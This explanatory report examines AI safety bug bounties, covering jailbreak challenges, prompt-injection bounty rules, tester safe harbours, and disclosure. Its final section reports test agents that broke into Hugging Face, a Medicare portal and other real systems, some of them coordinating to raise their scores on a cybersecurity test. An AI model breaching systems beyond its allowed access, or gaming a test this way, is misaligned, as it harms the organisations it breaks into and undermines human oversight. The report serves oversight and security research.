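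In 2026 Anthropic reported on its next version, Constitutional Classifiers++. Testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 high-risk flaws per thousand attempts, but the testers averaged nearly two attempts a minute, so many were probably automated or close variations on each other. The number of hours is more informative, and it was little more than half the total for the first test in 2024. Anthropic also did not separate bounty hunters from other testers. The new version wrongly refused only 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of ordinary use, which made it practical for customers, unlike the 2024 prototype.

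### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI began its own search for universal jailbreaks with its *Bio bug bounty*, which covered ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. It repeated the offer in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Each time, OpenAI chose participants with relevant experience and asked them to find one prompt that, in a new chat, would get the model to answer every question in a fixed set. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the series into a standing private programme and doubled the main reward (OpenAI, 2026).

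| Model | Applications | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak | Other prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 for using several prompts |
| GPT-5 | August to September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 for using several prompts |
| GPT-5.5 | April to June 2026 | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 from July | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, with no closing date | A set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

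In the first three rounds, OpenAI offered the main prize only to the first person to succeed. Someone who found a different universal jailbreak a day later was not guaranteed any payment, even though they would have given OpenAI a second flaw to fix. A standing programme at least gives people more time and doesn't require them to apply again for each new model.

The GPT-5.5 round required a non-disclosure agreement that covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications with OpenAI, and the standing programme also requires a non-disclosure agreement. When OpenAI announced the higher reward, it did not say whether anyone had won the earlier ones. It may have raised the reward because nobody had won, because too few skilled people had applied, or because it thought a jailbreak of its newer models would be more dangerous. These explanations have very different implications for how safe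 the models are, and outsiders cannot tell which is right.

### OpenAI's public programme, and Google's

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public, for flaws that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. Much of the program concerns AI agents, which can browse the web or act in a user's accounts. OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes control of someone else's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It also pays for reports of other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around its account restrictions.

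This programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to be rude or to provide information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. It refers to its private campaigns for specific dangers such as biology. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI now pays for many more kinds of flaw than in 2023, but it still prefers those it can fix one at a time.

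OpenAI's programme requires a prompt injection attack to work at least 50% of the time. According to the Forum post, its detailed rules accept less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a one-off. The threshold helps reviewers rule out flukes, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. But an attack that works 10% of the time could still harm about 100 people if it reached 1,000 similar agents, and a researcher could show that it was no fluke by running it several hundred times.

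SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum reward at $7,500, for reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and include clear steps for addressing it. OpenAI's security rewards are much larger. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* had already announced an increase in the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, describes a further increase that November. Critical flaws in core products can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses.

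The top security payment is therefore about 23 times the maximum reported for the public safety programme. However, OpenAI's largest safety reward, $50,000 for biology, exceeds its normal maximum for a critical security flaw. That reward is available only to people OpenAI has approved and who have agreed to confidentiality. Security flaws are also more likely to be recorded publicly. Under a policy published in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) adds security flaws reported by outsiders to a widely used public list of vulnerabilities, but does not add model-safety flaws such as jailbreaks.

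Google set similar limits. According to the Forum post, Google's AI rewards go up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws in its most important products. The highest priorities are attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions or reveal a user's sensitive data. Google also pays for reports of attacks that steal confidential model parameters and of some attacks that use its AI to make phishing more convincing. It does not pay for reports of jailbreaks that produce prohibited content or of made-up information in a model's output.

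### Few awards and no record of rejections

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* supports safety bounties but calls the existing ones too narrow. Its author wants all labs to pay for evidence that a model substantially helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and for evidence of any harmful scheming, such as blackmailing users. The author also considers OpenAI's 50% rule far too strict, because a terrorist group might need a jailbreak to work only once. But OpenAI's announcement applies that rule specifically to prompt injection, and its biology bounties cover the terrorist case separately. The objection is stronger for ordinary users who find a dangerous jailbreak by chance, because neither OpenAI's public programme nor Anthropic's would pay them for it.

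The labs defend the exclusion mainly on practical grounds. According to the Forum post, OpenAI's rules describe harmful content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". A public bounty for every jailbreak would also attract many trivial reports to read. The post suggests using language models to grade submissions, and giving newcomers a test environment where they could qualify for the private programmes. Anthropic's February challenge showed that automated grading can work at scale. The grader failed to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that fixing its faults would have changed 0.26% of outcomes. But it could compare submissions with a fixed set of questions and model answers, which a programme open to any kind of harm would not have.

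The post reports that OpenAI's public programme had made only six awards, and that payments over the previous three months averaged $250, which was also the minimum. It dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. A private trial before the launch could explain the earlier date, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention one.

OpenAI's security bounty was far busier. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports 409 rewarded flaws between April 2023 and the launch of the safety programme, or nearly 12 a month. The gap is not surprising, because security researchers had long experience of such work and could earn much more from it.

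According to the Forum post, the most likely explanation for the low number of safety awards is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have rejected valid reports to save money. The post recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons given and dangerous details removed. That would help researchers avoid wasted work and let outsiders see whether OpenAI was applying its rules fairly. The post also calls on labs to study whether their bounties make any difference to safety, since they may not.

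## What bounty results show outsiders: secrecy, legal protection and report volume

A developer can get everything it needs from a private bounty report. Its engineers reproduce the flaw, retrain a classifier or change the product, and pay the finder. Outsiders who want to judge the developer's claims learn nothing from the report unless somebody publishes it.

AI labs rarely claim that a system's safeguards never fail, which a single published report could refute. Anthropic's forecast, for example, allows for a highly effective universal jailbreak to be public on up to 10 to 20% of days. To test this forecast, outsiders would need to know when each such jailbreak became public and when Anthropic fixed it.

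A lack of reports supports a safety claim only if outsiders know who tested the system, how long they tested it, what access they had, and which reports the developer rejected.

### How much an unclaimed reward shows

Anthropic counted 339 participants in its public challenge of February 2025, and four of them passed every level. Suppose some other system has a flaw that each tester has a 4-in-339 chance (about 1.2%) of finding, and that testers work independently. The probability that *n* testers all miss it is (1 − 4/339)ⁿ, which is about 30% for 100 testers and about 2% for 339. Someone who initially gave the flaw a 50% chance of existing should lower that to about 23% after 100 testers fail to find it, and to just under 2% after 339 fail.

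Real testers are not independent, because they read the same posts and try the same tricks. If the 339 testers worked in groups of ten, and everyone in a group tried the same things, they would amount to about 34 independent testers. The chance that all of them would miss the flaw would be about two-thirds.

Participants also vary in effort. Anthropic estimates that the winners of its challenge worked at least three times as long as the average participant. A hundred people who each give up after an afternoon may together have almost no chance of succeeding.

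The success rate is also uncertain, because Anthropic's count left out everyone who failed the first level. If 1,000 people had entered in total (an invented figure), the rate would be 0.4%, and 100 testers from the same crowd would all miss the flaw about 67% of the time. If the flaw is a clearly universal jailbreak, which only one winning entry used, the right rate is 1 in 339, and 339 testers would all miss it 37% of the time rather than 2%.

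Outsiders also see only the reports that the developer accepts and publishes. Suppose hunters have a 90% chance of finding a flaw if it exists, and the developer accepts their report 80% of the time and publishes half of the reports it accepts. The flaw then has only a 36% chance of becoming public. If no report appears, an outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that the flaw exists should lower that estimate to 39%, compared with 9% if the developer published every finding. If the developer never publishes anything, the lack of public reports is not evidence either way.

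### Legal protection for testers

People who fear a ban or a lawsuit may not test a system at all. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI developers. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had terms of service that prohibited jailbreaking, even for research. The authors knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, after he helped show that it had a "visual plagiarism problem".

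Much of this evidence comes from the authors' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, so it cannot show how common suspensions were. The authors point out that they may have understated the deterrent because their sample leaves out people who decided against doing such research. They also report that some researchers pick milder attacks to avoid trouble, in which case the published findings will cover the most dangerous flaws least.

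Several developers already had safe harbours, but these covered ordinary security research. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed two broader promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue testers who followed its disclosure rules, and it would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend those testers' accounts, since a suspension can end a study without going to court. Testers would respect users' privacy and keep a flaw confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

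Attackers might call themselves researchers to gain protection. The paper proposes that protection depend on a person's conduct, which a court could examine afterwards. This works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company may have to decide immediately whether to block someone asking about nerve agents. To address this, the paper suggests that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or the developer could run a transparent appeals process for people it has suspended. A developer's promise not to sue or ban testers would not protect them from criminal law, which in some places covers generating certain images even for research.

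OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper, though the authors thought the limits of the safe harbour were still unclear. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that covers attempts to bypass safety measures or provoke unintended outputs (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. Each programme chooses whether to adopt it, so testers still have to check the rules of the company whose system they want to test.

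### Secrecy and dangerous methods

A safe harbour protects the tester but doesn't make the findings public. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard form for reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a report that reaches only one company can leave the others exposed.

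OpenAI's public vulnerability records leave out model-safety flaws. They also generally omit security flaws on OpenAI's own servers, so they mainly cover flaws in software that the company distributes. OpenAI asks finders to keep quiet until it has a fix or sufficient mitigation, and then agrees a publication date with them. Its policy sets no deadline comparable to the usual 90 days. Outsiders therefore cannot treat a short list of public records as evidence that OpenAI's models are safe.

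There are good reasons for some secrecy. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous to publish before the developer has fixed the flaw, and perhaps afterwards if it works on other models. Patrick Levermore discussed this risk in a 2023 study of safety bounties for the think tank Rethink Priorities. One expert he interviewed, Hjalmar Wijk, was concerned that bounty hunters would spread harmful techniques. Alex Rice of HackerOne thought that well-resourced attackers would find such techniques anyway, and that bounties made well-intentioned people more likely to find them first. His argument applies less to people who couldn't find a jailbreak themselves but could copy one.

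Levermore also saw a danger in secrecy, because people already post jailbreaks on social media and a bounty that requires confidentiality pays them to stop. He cited an argument that public reports of the Bing chatbot's strange behaviour in early 2023 did very little harm and got policymakers interested in AI risk. He wanted organisers to publish submissions by default, and to explain publicly whenever they thought one was too dangerous to release.

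Most of the information an outsider needs for the calculations above, such as the number of testers, their hours, their access and the reasons for rejecting reports, would not help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic published much of this for its 2025 challenge without publishing instructions for attackers. A developer might reasonably delay announcing a jailbreak, since the news could encourage others to look for one, but it could still release the totals after fixing the flaw.

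### Three designs for a safety bounty

Rethink Priorities recommended trials of three designs. Levermore ranked them by how much he thought they would reduce catastrophic risk, and the table lists them in that order.

| Design | What earns a reward | Who takes part | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent organisation or government sets the tests | A dangerous capability that earlier testers had missed | The public | $1 million | By default, if safe |
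| Lab runs a contest with a panel of judges | A flaw the panel considers important, or behaviour the lab tried to prevent | The public | $10,000 | Examples, without dangerous details |
| Trusted testers examine a private system | A broad range of findings | By invitation | $100,000 | Coordinated with the lab, or none |

The independent design is also the best of the three for checking claims, because the developer doesn't decide what counts as a failure. A trial would cost an estimated $500,000, compared with $50,000 for a lab contest. It would also work much better with the developer's cooperation, since a lab could otherwise ban the bounty hunters. The private bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI later set up are closer to the invitation-only design, which is the least likely to inform outsiders.

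Levermore expected bounties to produce vivid examples of AI failures, help identify talented testers, and act as a backup to audits, but to yield only a few new insights into existing systems. His main evidence was OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, which drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told him that none of the entries had given OpenAI's researchers a valuable new insight, and blamed this mainly on the contest's design. OpenAI had not published the entries when Levermore wrote. The prizes were small and the rules vague, so the contest is weak evidence about a well-funded bounty with precise criteria.

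Levermore was less confident about bounties on more capable systems, where a hunter might cause the behaviour the bounty is meant to detect. A professional team can use a sandbox, an environment closed off from real systems, to test whether a model can copy itself. A hunter might run the same test on the open internet, and the result could be irreversible. Levermore therefore recommended reviewing safety every year and stopping the bounties if they became too dangerous.

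### AI-written reports

Levermore did not foresee how much AI would add to the work of running a bounty. In 2026 several security programmes restricted or suspended submissions because they could not keep up. The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme for open-source software, stopped taking reports in late March. According to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), AI had caused reports to arrive faster than recipients could sort through them and fix the bugs. heise online's *Due to AI* reports that the software company Nextcloud suspended payments and would consider only reports that submitters had checked by hand, with screenshots to prove it.

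GitHub (2026) split its bounty into two programmes for reports made from 27 July. Researchers with a record of good findings can join an invitation-only programme that pays $20,000 for a high-severity flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. The public programme pays $5,000 and $10,000 respectively. Newcomers can make up to four submissions while they establish a track record. One critical finding or two high-severity ones is enough to qualify for the invitation-only programme.

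On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google still accepts supply-chain reports, and flaws closely linked to its AI products go to a separate programme, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google expects to give an update on the pause in early 2027.

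There are no comparable public figures for safety bounties. Invitation-only bounties are less exposed to worthless reports than public ones, because a lab can remove a tester who submits them. A false report about a model's behaviour may take longer to dismiss than one about code, since the model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

These restrictions also make a lack of reports weaker evidence that flaws are absent. A cap on newcomers' submissions saves reviewers' time but may exclude someone with a real finding. And if many hunters use the same AI model to search for flaws, they will tend to miss the same ones, so a thousand entrants could amount to far fewer independent testers.

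### How the 2026 agent failures came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, describes hundreds of agents that coordinated through a message board and hacked the company to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training and testing. According to its own account, relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it found in mid-August that an agent had entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

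*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework. In October the company disclosed four more incidents, including two it rated "critical" but had not discovered until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

McKerchar recounts in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a fourth case on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving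 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Where the companies have explained how a failure came to light, a review of internal records or a professional tester uncovered it. There is no public sign that a bounty report played a part. Mills credits outside researchers with disclosing some of OpenAI's incidents but does not mention a bounty. The same article, citing unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm.

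Bounty hunters had little chance of finding the three cases in Anthropic's review. The cases happened in private tests, with a misconfigured connection to the internet and without the safeguards on released models. The rate was three break-ins in 141,006 runs, so even someone who could have repeated 1,000 of those runs under the same conditions would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing one. The cases also weaken Levermore's contrast between careful professionals and careless hunters, because the professionals' tests reached real systems.

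Anthropic turned to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an outside check. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week investigation, gave METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information with it.
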